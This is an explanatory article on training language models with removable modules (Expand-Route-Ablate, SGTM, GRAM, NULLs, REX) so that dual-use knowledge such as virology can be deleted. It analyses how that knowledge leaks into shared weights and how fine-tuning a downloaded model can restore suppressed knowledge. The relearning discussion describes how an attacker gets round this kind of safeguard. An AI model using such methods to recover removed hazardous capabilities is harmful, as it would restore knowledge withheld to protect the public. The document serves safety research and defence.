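# Leakage into shared weights and relearning after a removable module is deleted

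## Removable modules and the question of whether deletion removes anything

A removable module is a part of a language model that developers set aside during training to hold knowledge of one domain, so that they can later remove that knowledge by deleting the module. The domain typically has both good and bad uses. Virology, for example, helps laboratories design vaccines but could also help someone build a weapon. Deletion fully removes the knowledge only if all of it is in the module. If some of it also leaked into the shared weights, which stay in the model, deletion may only have hidden it, and brief further training could bring it back.

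Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. As Anthropic points out in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, these safeguards leave the knowledge in the model unchanged, so an attacker who gets past them can still reach it. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its files, whoever runs it can switch the safeguards off.

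One answer is to keep the dangerous text out of training. Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it planned to release with open weights, according to The Indian Express article *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the restrictions scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures at the time of the report.

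Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities, though, and some developers want two versions. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. A company in that position would like a full version for vetted users and a restricted one for everybody else, without paying for two training runs. It could train one model with a removable module, then keep the module for vetted users and delete it for everybody else.

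Whether deletion really removes anything matters more when people can download the model. If the model runs on a hosted service with the module switched off, outsiders can only send prompts and do whatever fine-tuning the provider allows. Someone with a downloaded copy can keep training every parameter for as long as they can pay for the compute.

### How a language model stores what it learns

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token.

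Next-token loss measures how poor those predictions are. If the network gave probability $p$ to the token that followed, the loss at that position is $-\ln p$, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.05 gives a loss of 3.0. The average loss over text that the model did not train on is an easily computed but rough measure of how much the model knows about the subject of that text. Researchers who want to remove a domain track the forget loss, which is the average on text from that domain (the forget set), and the retain loss, which is the average on text whose knowledge should stay (the retain set). They want the forget loss to be high and the retain loss to be low.

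Training consists of repeating one step. The network makes its predictions on a batch of text, which is the forward pass. A second calculation, the backward pass, then works out for every parameter how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. That quantity is the gradient, and the update shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

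where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the shift. Nothing in $L$ refers to where in the network a fact ends up. Ordinary training therefore mixes virology into weights that also serve chemistry and plain English, and no one can afterwards point to the virology and cut it out.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a much smaller body of text. People routinely use it to adapt models to their own purposes, but an attacker can use it to reteach a model what a developer removed.

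The networks discussed here are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Within these layers, attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward neurons process each position separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Neurons, attention heads and experts can all serve as modules.

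### Training a part of the network for deletion

The developer first labels the training data, or as much of it as possible, as forget or retain. On a forget document, the shared weights and the module make the prediction together, but the developer sets the shared weights' gradients to zero before the update so that only the module changes. The shared weights have to take part because a virology paper is mostly ordinary scientific prose. When they handle that prose, the module only needs to learn what is specific to virology.

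Developers train the shared weights on retain documents with the module switched off at least some of the time, so that the model's general ability does not come to depend on the module. When training ends, they ablate the module, usually by setting its weights to zero.

Five systems have put versions of this scheme into practice:

- Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, presented Expand-Route-Ablate in October 2024. It adds new neurons to some layers, steers the learning from chosen forget tokens into them, and deletes them.
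- Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, followed in December 2025 with SGTM (Selective Gradient Masking). Its module can be tiny: in their model of English Wikipedia, one attention head in 32 and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer.
- Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, introduced NULLs in June 2026. Every source, down to a single Wikipedia article, gets its own sparse selection from a pool of "sink" neurons, while a shared backbone goes on learning from everything.
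- Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) in July 2026. It has one small module for each sensitive domain, and a deployment can keep any combination of them.
- Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, described REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) in October 2026. It takes a mixture-of-experts model that has already finished pretraining and moves the hazardous knowledge into newly added experts.

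NULLs and REX both fit this scheme only loosely. In NULLs, every document updates the backbone, so isolation depends on the sinks fitting the facts peculiar to a source before the backbone does. Ghosal and colleagues also intend it for copyright claims and personal data, where the target is one newspaper's article rather than a field of science. REX has to remove knowledge that is already spread throughout the model, which is harder than keeping it out.

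As far as public information goes, no production model uses any of the five. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says it has not applied the method to any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. The closest case is *Safin-1.5* (Safin Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), from the laboratory behind REX. The team applied REX to the laboratory's own 35-billion-parameter model, with one set of removable experts for biology and cybersecurity together. It calls the copy without those experts "the deployed model", but the phrase refers to that copy's role in the training loop. No public release of that copy, or product built on it, is known.

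### Suppression and removal

A model can fail a virology test because its knowledge has been suppressed or because it has been removed. Suppressed knowledge no longer shows in the model's behavior, but the weights still encode it. After removal, the weights no longer give any help in regaining the knowledge. Cloud and colleagues make the same distinction when they define robust unlearning as requiring that the model lack the internal mechanisms a task needs, not just perform poorly at the task.

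A hypothetical model answers 80% of a four-option virology test correctly, where guessing would score 25%. Two teams each make a restricted copy of it, and both copies score 26%. Someone then fine-tunes each copy on the same hundred virology articles. After fifty updates, the first copy scores 75% and the second scores 30%. The second needs thousands more updates and far more text to reach the first one's score.

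Fine-tuning had less to do in the first copy, where the layers that recognise virus families and connect genes to functions were intact and a change further along garbled their output. One small correction undoes the garbling and restores all the facts at once. The second copy had nothing to restore, so it learned roughly what a hundred articles can teach. A further test is to ask the first copy about viruses that none of the articles mentions. If it can now answer, the knowledge was already in its weights, unless general biology is enough to work out the answers.

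These two cases are extremes, and a real model may fall between them, with some facts removed and others still stored but inaccessible. A model can also score 26% because the whole network is damaged. Such a model will do badly on virology and everything else, and it may relearn virology slowly because it learns everything slowly. A high forget loss is therefore hard to interpret without the retain loss.

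Suppression may be an adequate defence against someone who can only type prompts, but it is a poor one against someone with the weights, which an open release makes available to every user.

### The data-filtered model as a reference

Any competent model can learn virology from enough virology text, so relearning speed has to be compared with how fast a model that never had the knowledge learns it. The data-filtered model provides this comparison. It has the same design and is trained from scratch on the same corpus without the labelled forget data. Cloud and colleagues call it a gold standard for unlearning, and Ghosal and colleagues use the same term for retraining without the source. A workable definition of removal is that, after deletion, the model does no better on the forget set than the data-filtered model and relearns that data no faster.

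The comparison has to give every model the same amount of fine-tuning. In their main experiments, Roland and colleagues fine-tune each model on the same 512 sequences from the removed domain, about half a million tokens. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that even data-filtered models would partly recover with much more data or computing power.

A loss figure is awkward to compare across domains and model sizes, because each further reduction in loss takes more training than the one before. Roland and colleagues therefore convert it into a compute ratio. They train a baseline model on all the data and fit a curve $L(s)$ to its loss on the domain at each training step $s$. For another model $M$ with loss $\ell_M$ on that domain, and a baseline that finished at $\ell_{\mathrm{BL}}$,

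$$\mathrm{CR}(M) = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_M)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\mathrm{BL}})}$$

If the baseline trained for 100,000 steps and had reached $\ell_M$ by step 40,000, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the baseline, and a lower ratio means it knows less. Each model is compared with a baseline of its own size, so a large model with a ratio of 0.4 may still know more virology than a small one with 0.6. Roland and colleagues warn that their bigger models remain better at the forgotten material in absolute terms.

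The reference model's training leaves out only the forget data that somebody labelled, and labelling at scale is inaccurate. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flags is relevant, and using it discards over 8% of the training data. The filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. A network with a module might do better here, because the module already holds the relevant features and may take up much of the learning from the missed documents, an effect that Cloud and colleagues named absorption. Deleting the module can therefore leave less knowledge behind than the "gold standard" has.

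A model can also predict some facts whose source was perfectly filtered out of its training data. Ghosal and colleagues sorted facts that appear in only one Wikipedia article by whether a model retrained without that article could still predict them. It could predict some, presumably from related material. So a correct answer after deletion does not by itself prove that anything leaked into the shared weights, because the retrained model might have given it too.

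Data filtering is also expensive, because each combination of permitted domains needs its own model, and four domains make sixteen combinations. Training that many frontier models would cost too much, so data-filtered models are mostly used as a baseline in experiments on small networks.

### Unlearning after training

The usual alternative is post-hoc unlearning, which edits the model after training. It takes much less compute than retraining, and developers don't have to decide in advance what to isolate. The method most often used for comparison is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2024 together with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

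RMU works on the hidden state, the list of numbers that stands for a token partway through the network. The developer picks one layer to monitor, draws a random direction $u$, and fine-tunes the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \left\| \phi_\theta(t) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \left\| \phi_\theta(t) - \phi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t) \right\|^2$$

Here $\phi_\theta(t)$ is the hidden state of token $t$ at the monitored layer, and $\phi_{\mathrm{ref}}(t)$ is its value before editing. The first term moves the hidden states of forget text towards the meaningless vector $c\,u$, so that later layers receive noise and predict badly. The constant $c$ sets the length of this vector. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, keeps the hidden states of retain text close to their original values.

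People suspect that RMU suppresses hazardous knowledge rather than removing it, because its objective permits this. The objective is satisfied once hazardous text produces noise at one layer, and a network could achieve that by learning to recognise such text and scramble it while keeping the underlying facts. In the version that Jin and colleagues write out, the updates change only feed-forward weights in a few early layers. Relearning experiments are needed to test whether the knowledge is still there. RMU is also only one method of post-hoc unlearning. Roland and colleagues test a different one, MaxEnt, and Jin and colleagues run RMU alongside eight others.

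REX also blurs the distinction between the two approaches by using both. After Jin and colleagues delete the added experts, they run a light RMU pass over the remaining experts, because deletion leaves part of the hazardous knowledge in the original experts and part in attention and other weights that the relocation step never updates.

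## How knowledge meant for a module reaches the shared weights

REX leaves hazardous knowledge behind partly because it starts from a model that already has that knowledge. When a developer trains with a module from the first step, the shared weights start out random, so any forget knowledge they hold at the end came from an update during training. The update rules can therefore be used to find where a leak is possible, but not to determine how large it is.

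### What each system updates

Expand-Route-Ablate, SGTM and GRAM differ in which gradients they discard on labelled forget text.

Expand-Route-Ablate is one use of a more general technique that Cloud and colleagues call gradient routing. The backward pass works from the loss towards the input. At each intermediate number $v$ it adds up the gradients arriving from every quantity $u$ that the network computed directly from $v$. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight $\alpha$ that depends on the training text:

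$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u} \, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

A gradient weight of 1 everywhere gives ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient, and a negative weight reverses it, so the parameters behind it move away from fitting the text. The forward pass stays the same.

In their main unlearning experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on simple children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentions a tree, a forest or woodland. They added 64 neurons to the feed-forward part of each of the first five of the model's eight layers. For a token such as "tree", the added neurons received the full gradient, while the original neurons in those layers received it multiplied by −0.75. This multiplier rose towards 1 for words that are also common in other stories,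 so "the" trained the whole network normally. Stories outside the forget set always trained the whole network, including the added neurons. In a larger, 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed just 20 virology-related tokens, such as "RNA" and "virus", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. There the multiplier for the other neurons was so close to zero that it effectively blocked the gradient.

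SGTM follows the basic scheme on every labelled document. It calculates the shared weights' gradients normally on forget documents but discards them, and it switches the module off on retain documents. Text whose classification is uncertain goes into a third, unlabelled group, which trains the whole network and can be the largest of the three. In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues put a random tenth of the non-biology text in the retain group and left the rest unlabelled.

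GRAM decides partly at random which weights learn from each batch, whereas SGTM uses fixed rules. On a batch from a sensitive domain, that domain's module always learns, and the shared weights also learn with probability $p_{as}$. On a batch of general text, the shared weights always learn, and with probability $p_{cr}$ one randomly chosen module runs and learns alongside them. Roland and colleagues set $p_{as}$ to 0.3 and $p_{cr}$ to 0.5 for children's stories, and to 0.5 and 0.2 for their more realistic domains (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code).

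| System | Training text | Active in the forward pass | What the update changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand-Route-Ablate | Routed forget tokens | Everything | Module; shared weights wherever no mask sits in the way |
| Expand-Route-Ablate | All other tokens | Everything | Everything |
| SGTM | Labelled forget | Everything | Module only |
| SGTM | Unlabelled | Everything | Everything |
| SGTM | Labelled retain | Shared weights only | Shared weights only |
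| GRAM | Sensitive domain | Shared weights and that domain's module | That module; shared weights with probability $p_{as}$ |
| GRAM | General text | Shared weights; a random module with probability $p_{cr}$ | Everything that was active |

### Parameters that the mask misses

In a feed-forward layer, the up-projection weights compute the neurons' activations from the hidden state, and the down-projection weights turn those activations into a contribution to the hidden state. Expand-Route-Ablate masks gradients at the activations, between the two sets of weights, so it protects the up-projection but not the down-projection.

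Take one shared neuron and one module neuron, with up-projection weights $a_s$ and $a_m$ and down-projection weights $b_s$ and $b_m$. For an input $x$ the layer outputs

$$y = b_s h_s + b_m h_m, \qquad h_s = a_s x, \quad h_m = a_m x$$

Let $x = 1$, $a_s = 1$, $b_s = 1$, $a_m = 2$ and $b_m = 0.5$. The activations are then $h_s = 1$ and $h_m = 2$, and the output $y$ is 2. Suppose the input is forget text, the right output is 3, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-3)^2$, so the gradient at the output is $y - 3 = -1$. The gradient for a down-projection weight is this output gradient times its neuron's activation. The gradient for an up-projection weight is the output gradient times its neuron's down-projection weight and the input.

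| Gradient | Ordinary training | Activation gradient masked | Parameter gradients masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared up-projection $a_s$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared down-projection $b_s$ | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Module up-projection $a_m$ | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Module down-projection $b_m$ | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Passed back to earlier layers | −2 | −1 | −2 |

The activation mask sets $\partial L/\partial h_s$ to zero, which stops the update to $a_s$. But the gradient for $b_s$ is $(y-3)\,h_s$, which doesn't involve $\partial L/\partial h_s$, so $b_s$ still moves from 1 to 1.1 at a learning rate of 0.1. If the module is then deleted, the layer outputs 1.1 instead of the 1.0 it would have output without the update. Learning from forget text has moved this output towards the right answer. Ordinary training would have raised it to 1.21, so the activation mask stops only about half of the leak. SGTM's parameter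 masking leaves the output at 1.0.

The negative weight in Expand-Route-Ablate offsets part of this. When the weight is −0.75 instead of 0, $a_s$ shrinks to 0.925, $b_s$ grows to 1.1, and the layer without its module outputs about 1.02. The two changes may not cancel as well on another text.

The last row of the table shows a separate drawback of masking activations. The earlier layers, including module neurons that are supposed to be learning, receive half the signal they would otherwise get. Shilov and colleagues think this is why the method disrupts training more than theirs does.

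A scheme can also leave parameters other than down-projections open to updates from forget text. Expand-Route-Ablate puts no mask on attention or on the layers outside its chosen ones. SGTM masks embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) by default, but Shilov and colleagues let both kinds of text update them in an experiment that removes Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Many Spanish tokens never occur in the English text, so their vectors would otherwise have gone largely untrained. The model also uses these vectors to score possible next tokens, so forget text trained part of the output stage too. All training text also updates SGTM's normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden state. These layers have few parameters and probably can't store many facts, but no one has tested them separately in this setting.

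Some developers may want to let a module's knowledge reach the shared weights, because full masking can leave the module poorly trained. With full masking, SGTM's 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model had a biology loss, even before deletion, that an ordinary model would reach with 85% less compute. That makes it a bad candidate for vetted users who need the full version. Shilov and colleagues then let biology text update the feed-forward down-projections and the embeddings, and enlarged the module from 64 to 256 neurons per layer. These changes cut the compute shortfall before deletion to 30%. After deletion it was 88%, compared with 99% with full masking and 95% for a model trained without the biology articles, so the relaxed version removed less than filtering did. The module size and the share of labelled retain text also changed, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference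 comes from letting biology text update those weights.

A more direct test compares SGTM with four alternatives on the same Wikipedia task. All reserve a module of SGTM's default size where the method allows.

- Joint Projection is SGTM with the down-projections of both the feed-forward part and attention left open to biology text.
- Joint Attention also opens every attention head, which leaves a mask only on the feed-forward up-projection. Shilov and colleagues note that it closely resembles Memorization Sinks, an earlier method by Ghosal and colleagues.
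- Activation Masking switches the shared neurons and heads off in the forward pass on biology text, so the module has to predict without them.
- The 2024 method masks activation gradients in selected layers. This version uses zeros, without the negative weights of the tree experiment.

SGTM had the highest biology loss at any given loss on other topics. Joint Projection and Joint Attention ended with a lower loss on other topics than SGTM, but their trade-off was worse than that of both SGTM and data filtering. Joint Projection differs from SGTM only in its open down-projections, so comparing the two gives the best available evidence that the leak in the two-neuron example matters in a real network.

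The other two results are harder to interpret. Activation Masking and the 2024 method followed roughly the same trade-off curve as filtering out the biology articles, but they trained much less efficiently. The 2024 method ended training with both losses at about the level the filtered model had reached after 20% of its training. It differs from SGTM in which layers it masks and where it places the mask, so the experiment can't separate the effects of disruption from those of leakage. All of these results come from one domain and one small model.

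### Forget text without a label

None of the rules can keep an unidentified forget document from training the shared weights. Expand-Route-Ablate treats such a document as retain text and trains the whole network on it. SGTM does the same with anything in its unlabelled group. GRAM normally assumes that every label is right, but for an experiment with half the labels missing, Roland and colleagues added a rule that runs and updates the shared weights and every module together on unlabelled text.

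Labels usually apply to whole documents, so they inevitably miss some relevant passages. In the Wikipedia experiment, each article was labeled only with its highest-scoring topic. An article on a disease could be labeled as medicine but contain paragraphs of cell biology, which would then train the shared weights.

If a missed document ends up in SGTM's unlabelled group, the module is active and can take up some of the learning, but in the retain group the module is off and only the shared weights can learn the material. Shilov and colleagues measured little leakage in their bilingual experiments, but they put every undetected Spanish story in the unlabelled group, so they never tested Spanish text in the retain group. The Wikipedia retain group, a random tenth of the articles not labelled as biology, may well have contained some biology.

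GRAM has a similar weakness. In the realistic experiments, it turns on one of four modules, chosen at random, for one general batch in five. If a virology paper is mislabelled as general text, the virology module therefore has only a one in twenty chance of being on when the model trains on the paper. Otherwise, the shared weights learn it without that module.

### Updates that developers allow

GRAM deliberately lets some of the data meant for modules update the shared weights, because a virology paper can also contain useful information about scientific writing, statistics or chemistry. Roland and colleagues tested this on children's stories, with four topics reserved for modules. They varied $p_{as}$, the fraction of reserved stories that update the shared weights. When $p_{as}$ was 0, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on deleted ones. When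 it was 1, the ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89, so the model also got better at the topics it was supposed to lose.

The shared weights learned nothing directly from labelled forget stories in the run that scored 0.69, so that score does not reflect a leak through $p_{as}$. Models trained without those topics scored 0.78 in the same setting, because they learned most of the language needed for a new story from stories on other topics. The permitted updates raised the score from 0.69 to 0.89. NULLs has no equivalent of $p_{as}$ and always allows these updates.

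In the realistic experiments, GRAM also drew text from the sensitive domains three or four times as often as ordinary training would. With $p_{as}$ at 0.5 and a factor of three, the shared weights received about 1.5 times as many virology updates as in a baseline model. GRAM's deletion results were still close to those of data-filtered models. The most likely explanation is that an update adds less virology knowledge to the shared weights when the virology module is running and has already learned to make the prediction.

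A developer can also allow such updates by accident. Large training runs often use gradient accumulation, which splits a batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and updates once. If one micro-batch is virology and the next is general text, their gradients can't be separated once they are added together. Roland and colleagues prevent this by running each module that shouldn't learn on detached copies of its parameters, which give the same output but collect no gradient. They mainly worried that general text would dilute the modules' small signal. They call stray virology gradients in the shared weights "largely benign" because those weights are large and $p_{as}$ already lets such gradients through, but the second reason doesn't apply to a system meant to block them completely.

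### Facts that the retained text also teaches

Some knowledge reaches the shared weights from text that nobody wanted to remove. Much of what a person would need to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing only the weapons-specific text may leave a model able to work out the rest. Cloud and colleagues call such capabilities entangled. They hope that gradient routing can remove capabilities more precisely than filtering does, but accept that removing one capability may necessarily damage another that depends on it.

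One of their image experiments shows how strong the effect can be. On handwritten digits from 5 to 9, they trained an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and whose decoder rebuilds it. They then froze the encoder and trained a new decoder on all ten digits. It rebuilt 0 to 4, which the encoder had never seen, as accurately as 5 to 9, with an average error of 0.08 for both. The strokes that make up a 5 or an 8 are evidently enough to describe a 2. Adding a penalty that kept the compressed numbers small raised the error to 0.27 on the unseen digits and 0.11 on the others. Making the unseen digits harder to rebuild therefore took an extra constraint, which also reduced accuracy on the digits they wanted to keep.

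A milder example comes from the Wikipedia experiment, where dropping medicine, chemistry and environmental articles along with biology raised the loss on biology more than dropping biology alone did. The model had been learning some biology from the neighbouring articles. A data-filtered model learns the same biology from them, so comparing against such a model doesn't reveal this route. The route still matters to anyone worried about the model having hazardous knowledge.

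### Shared weights that come to need the module

If the shared weights always train with the module running, they can come to rely on it. Deleting it then damages the whole model.

Expand-Route-Ablate never switches its added neurons off during training. Deleting them from the 0.7-billion-parameter model raised the loss on virology text by 1.69 and on ordinary educational web pages by 1.94, which left the model broken. Cloud and colleagues repaired it with 32 steps of fine-tuning on the web pages, while blocking gradients to the deleted neurons. The small story model usually needed no more than two steps on 64 retain stories. What Expand-Route-Ablate removed can be judged only from the repaired model.

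SGTM avoids the problem by training on retain documents with the module off. In GRAM, $p_{cr}$ sets how often general text runs with a module active during training, and Roland and colleagues found that both extremes hurt performance on general stories. At $p_{cr} = 0$, where general text never ran with a module, the compute ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all modules deleted but 0.87 with one switched on. At $p_{cr} = 1$, where it always ran with one, the ratio with all modules deleted fell to 0.79. Between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. The forget ratio fell from 0.77 to 0.71 over the sweep, but part of the drop at the upper end may come from the model getting worse at general text too.

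Knowledge could also pass from the module into the shared layers that come before it. Nardo (2025) argued in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* that a model has no pressure to duplicate hazardous knowledge outside the module. A commenter on the post conjectured that gradients flowing back through the module would teach the earlier layers the same thing. The commenter gave about 63% odds that the network would still learn the unwanted behaviour to a significant degree, but offered no experiment. In the two-neuron layer, this gradient is the −1 that still reaches earlier layers after the activation mask. SGTM discards it for shared weights on labelled forget text. The leak remains possible on unlabelled text, on the forget batches where GRAM updates the shared weights, and in the unmasked parts of Expand-Route-Ablate. The commenter suggested placing a stop-gradient, which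 passes values forwards but blocks gradients, just before the module.

Cloud and colleagues also worry that, on routed tokens, the original neurons may learn to make "tree" less likely while the added neurons learn to make it more likely, which they call an "internal tug of war". If this effect were strong, deletion would leave shared weights that detect where "tree" belongs and lower its probability there, which is suppression. Their preliminary measurements suggest otherwise. Compared with a model that had never seen the forget stories, the Expand-Route-Ablate model had a higher loss on unrouted forget tokens and a lower loss on routed ones. A tug of war should have raised the loss most on the routed tokens.

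### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues propose that absorption counteracts leakage through these routes. In their account, routing some labelled text to the module first creates features there that are useful for a wider range of text. When the model then trains on related unlabelled text, those features are active and improve its predictions. This leaves a smaller error, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same features.

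The two-neuron layer shows why this could work. Suppose labelled forget text has already trained the module until $b_m = 1$. When an unlabelled text with the same content arrives, the output is $1 + 2 = 3$, which is correct. The error is zero, so every gradient is zero and the shared weights don't change. If the module is off when the text arrives, the output is 1, the error is −2, and both shared weights receive a gradient of −2, so the knowledge leaks into them. Real predictions are never perfect, so absorption can reduce leakage but not stop it.

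The argument holds only if the module learns the domain early, is running whenever related text appears, and is large enough to hold the domain's facts. Nardo describes the module as a "path of least resistance" for hazardous facts, and says that a module too small to hold them would force the network to store some elsewhere. The size condition may matter for SGTM, whose default module never learned biology well.

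Cloud and colleagues tested the first step directly. In a 303-million-parameter model, whenever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient to all but one entry of the hidden state in layers 6 to 18. After training, the token whose output vector lined up best with that entry was "California", followed by variants of the word and then Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, none of which they had routed. The top 300 also included seemingly unrelated words such as "timeout" and "villain". The result shows that routing one word draws in related ones, although words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors anyway. The list doesn't show whether the rest of the network learned less about the western states.

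That last step, absorption, is harder to establish. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled forget text produced larger relative updates in the module than in the shared weights, which is consistent with absorption. Both they and Roland and colleagues found that when labels were missing, deleting a module removed more of the target knowledge than filtering did. Roland and colleagues still call absorption a hypothesis and leave direct investigation to future work. Even without absorption, the module would learn something from unlabelled forget text, because it is running and its weights can change.

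### Why DEMix does not show it

DEMix (Gururangan et al., 2021) gives each domain its own expert in every layer and runs only that domain's expert. Cloud and colleagues built a version with one expert for retain stories and one for tree stories, then deleted the tree-story expert. Unless every tree story had a label, deleting that expert made the model better at tree stories.

An unlabelled tree story counts as retain text, so the retain expert runs on it and the tree expert does not. Nothing the tree expert has learned can reduce the error on that story, so the retain expert has to learn about trees itself. It also trains on far more text than the tree expert, which sees only the labelled tree stories. After the tree expert is deleted, the retain expert handles the tree stories and predicts them better than the tree expert did.

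Roland and colleagues found a related weakness when they tried DEMix on children's stories with four small reserved topics. Its compute ratio was only 0.25 on general stories and 0.18 on retained topics. They attribute this to DEMix having no shared feed-forward part, so each expert has to learn basic language from its own text. GRAM's modules run on top of a shared feed-forward part that already has basic language.

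The comparison supports the absorption account, but it isn't a clean test, because DEMix also splits the text between its experts and lets every story update attention and the other shared parameters. A cleaner test would leave Expand-Route-Ablate unchanged except for switching off its added neurons on unlabelled stories. If absorption is what protects the original neurons, their tree knowledge should then rise to about the level that filtering leaves.

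## What the model still knows right after deletion

Researchers can't tell from the update rules how much forget knowledge reaches the shared weights. The test that needs the least compute is to delete the module, run the remaining model on held-out forget text, and compare its loss with that of a data-filtered model. It requires no further training, so researchers can repeat it across many model sizes and labelling rates. A high loss could still mean that the knowledge is suppressed rather than absent, and only fine-tuning can test that properly.

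### Why a high forget loss can mislead

At each position in a text, a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Deleting neurons can shift some logits a lot while leaving the model's knowledge intact. Suppose a model gives "virus" a probability of 0.5 at a position where the word belongs, and deletion lowers the logit for "virus" by 15 everywhere. The probability drops to about 3 in 10 million, and the loss at that position rises from 0.69 to 15. But the logit is still higher in virology papers than in recipes, so the model still has the information about where the word belongs. Adding 15 back to that logit restores the old prediction exactly.

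Shilov and colleagues correct for this with logit calibration. After ablation they add one trainable number to each token's logit, 50,257 in all, and fit these numbers to minimise

$$\ell_{\text{forget}} + 100\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

The weight of 100 keeps calibration from lowering the forget loss by making the model worse on other text. Every model in a comparison is calibrated, including the data-filtered ones. Each added number is the same in every context, so calibration can teach a model how common a virology term is but not when to use it.

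But calibration only undoes errors that a fixed adjustment per word can correct. If the shared weights scrambled the hidden states of virology text, as RMU does, the calibrated loss would stay high even though the facts were still stored.

An average loss can also mislead, because a few tokens with extreme losses can raise it while the model still predicts most of the text well. For example, a model with a loss of 2 on 95 tokens of a biology passage and 22 on the other five has an average loss of 3, the same as a model with a loss of 3 on every token. Shilov and colleagues therefore plotted the calibrated loss of every token in their biology test set. Compared with the filtered models, SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses and no large group of extreme ones. Its high average therefore doesn't come from a few words whose predicted probability fell close to zero after deletion.

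Cloud and colleagues similarly worried that, in their 0.7-billion-parameter model, deletion might only have made the 20 virology tokens they routed improbable. But when they left those tokens out of the calculation, the loss on virology text still rose by 1.64 after deletion, compared with 1.69 when they included them. Deletion therefore affected more than those 20 tokens, although most of the rise reflects the general damage it did to this model.

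Roland and colleagues found that, in individual sentences, deleting GRAM's virology module raised the loss on words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly changed it on grammar words or general vocabulary. We would expect this pattern if deletion removed only virology. However, they chose the sentences as illustrations, and MaxEnt, the post-hoc method they tested, produced the same pattern. Fine-tuning later reversed most of MaxEnt's effect, so the pattern can't distinguish removal from suppression.

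Generated text gives a rougher check. Cloud and colleagues prompted their story models with a sentence about a big oak tree. A model trained without tree stories wrote about the oak as a character called Bob, who goes shopping for thread. The Expand-Route-Ablate model produced broken sentences, such as "So one day it got a yummy." It made similar mistakes in stories about a girl named Lily that were unrelated to trees, so part of its high forget loss probably comes from damaged grammar.

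GRAM's samples are more fluent. Roland and colleagues gave several models the start of a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. The model trained on everything continued with a spaceship. GRAM without its alien module wrote about tiny robots working in the fields, and the filtered model also wrote about a robot. Each continuation is a single random sample, but the GRAM model seems to have lost the topic and kept the ability to tell a story.

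### Expressing a loss as an amount of training

To calculate compute ratios, Roland and colleagues measure the baseline's loss on each domain about 100 times during training and fit this curve to the results:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}, \qquad L^{-1}(\ell) = \left(\frac{A}{\ell}\right)^{1/\alpha} - s_0$$

Here $s$ is the training step, and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The curve has no lower limit above zero, so a model that beats the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

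Shilov and colleagues use a compute penalty instead. They train four ordinary models of 34 to 254 million parameters, each with an amount of data in proportion to its size, and fit $\ell = a\,C^{-\beta}$ to their final losses, where $C$ is the training compute. If the full-size baseline ends with loss $\ell_{\mathrm{BL}}$, a model with loss $\ell_M$ has a penalty of

$$1 - \frac{C(\ell_M)}{C(\ell_{\mathrm{BL}})} = 1 - \left(\frac{\ell_{\mathrm{BL}}}{\ell_M}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

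A penalty of 95% means that ordinary training would need only 5% of the compute to reach the same loss. A high penalty means successful removal on forget data but unwanted damage to performance on all other data.

Small differences in loss produce large differences on both scales. If $\beta$ were 0.1, a loss 10% above the baseline's would give a penalty of 61%, because $(1/1.1)^{10}$ is about 0.39. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s_0 = 0$, the same loss would give a compute ratio of 0.39.

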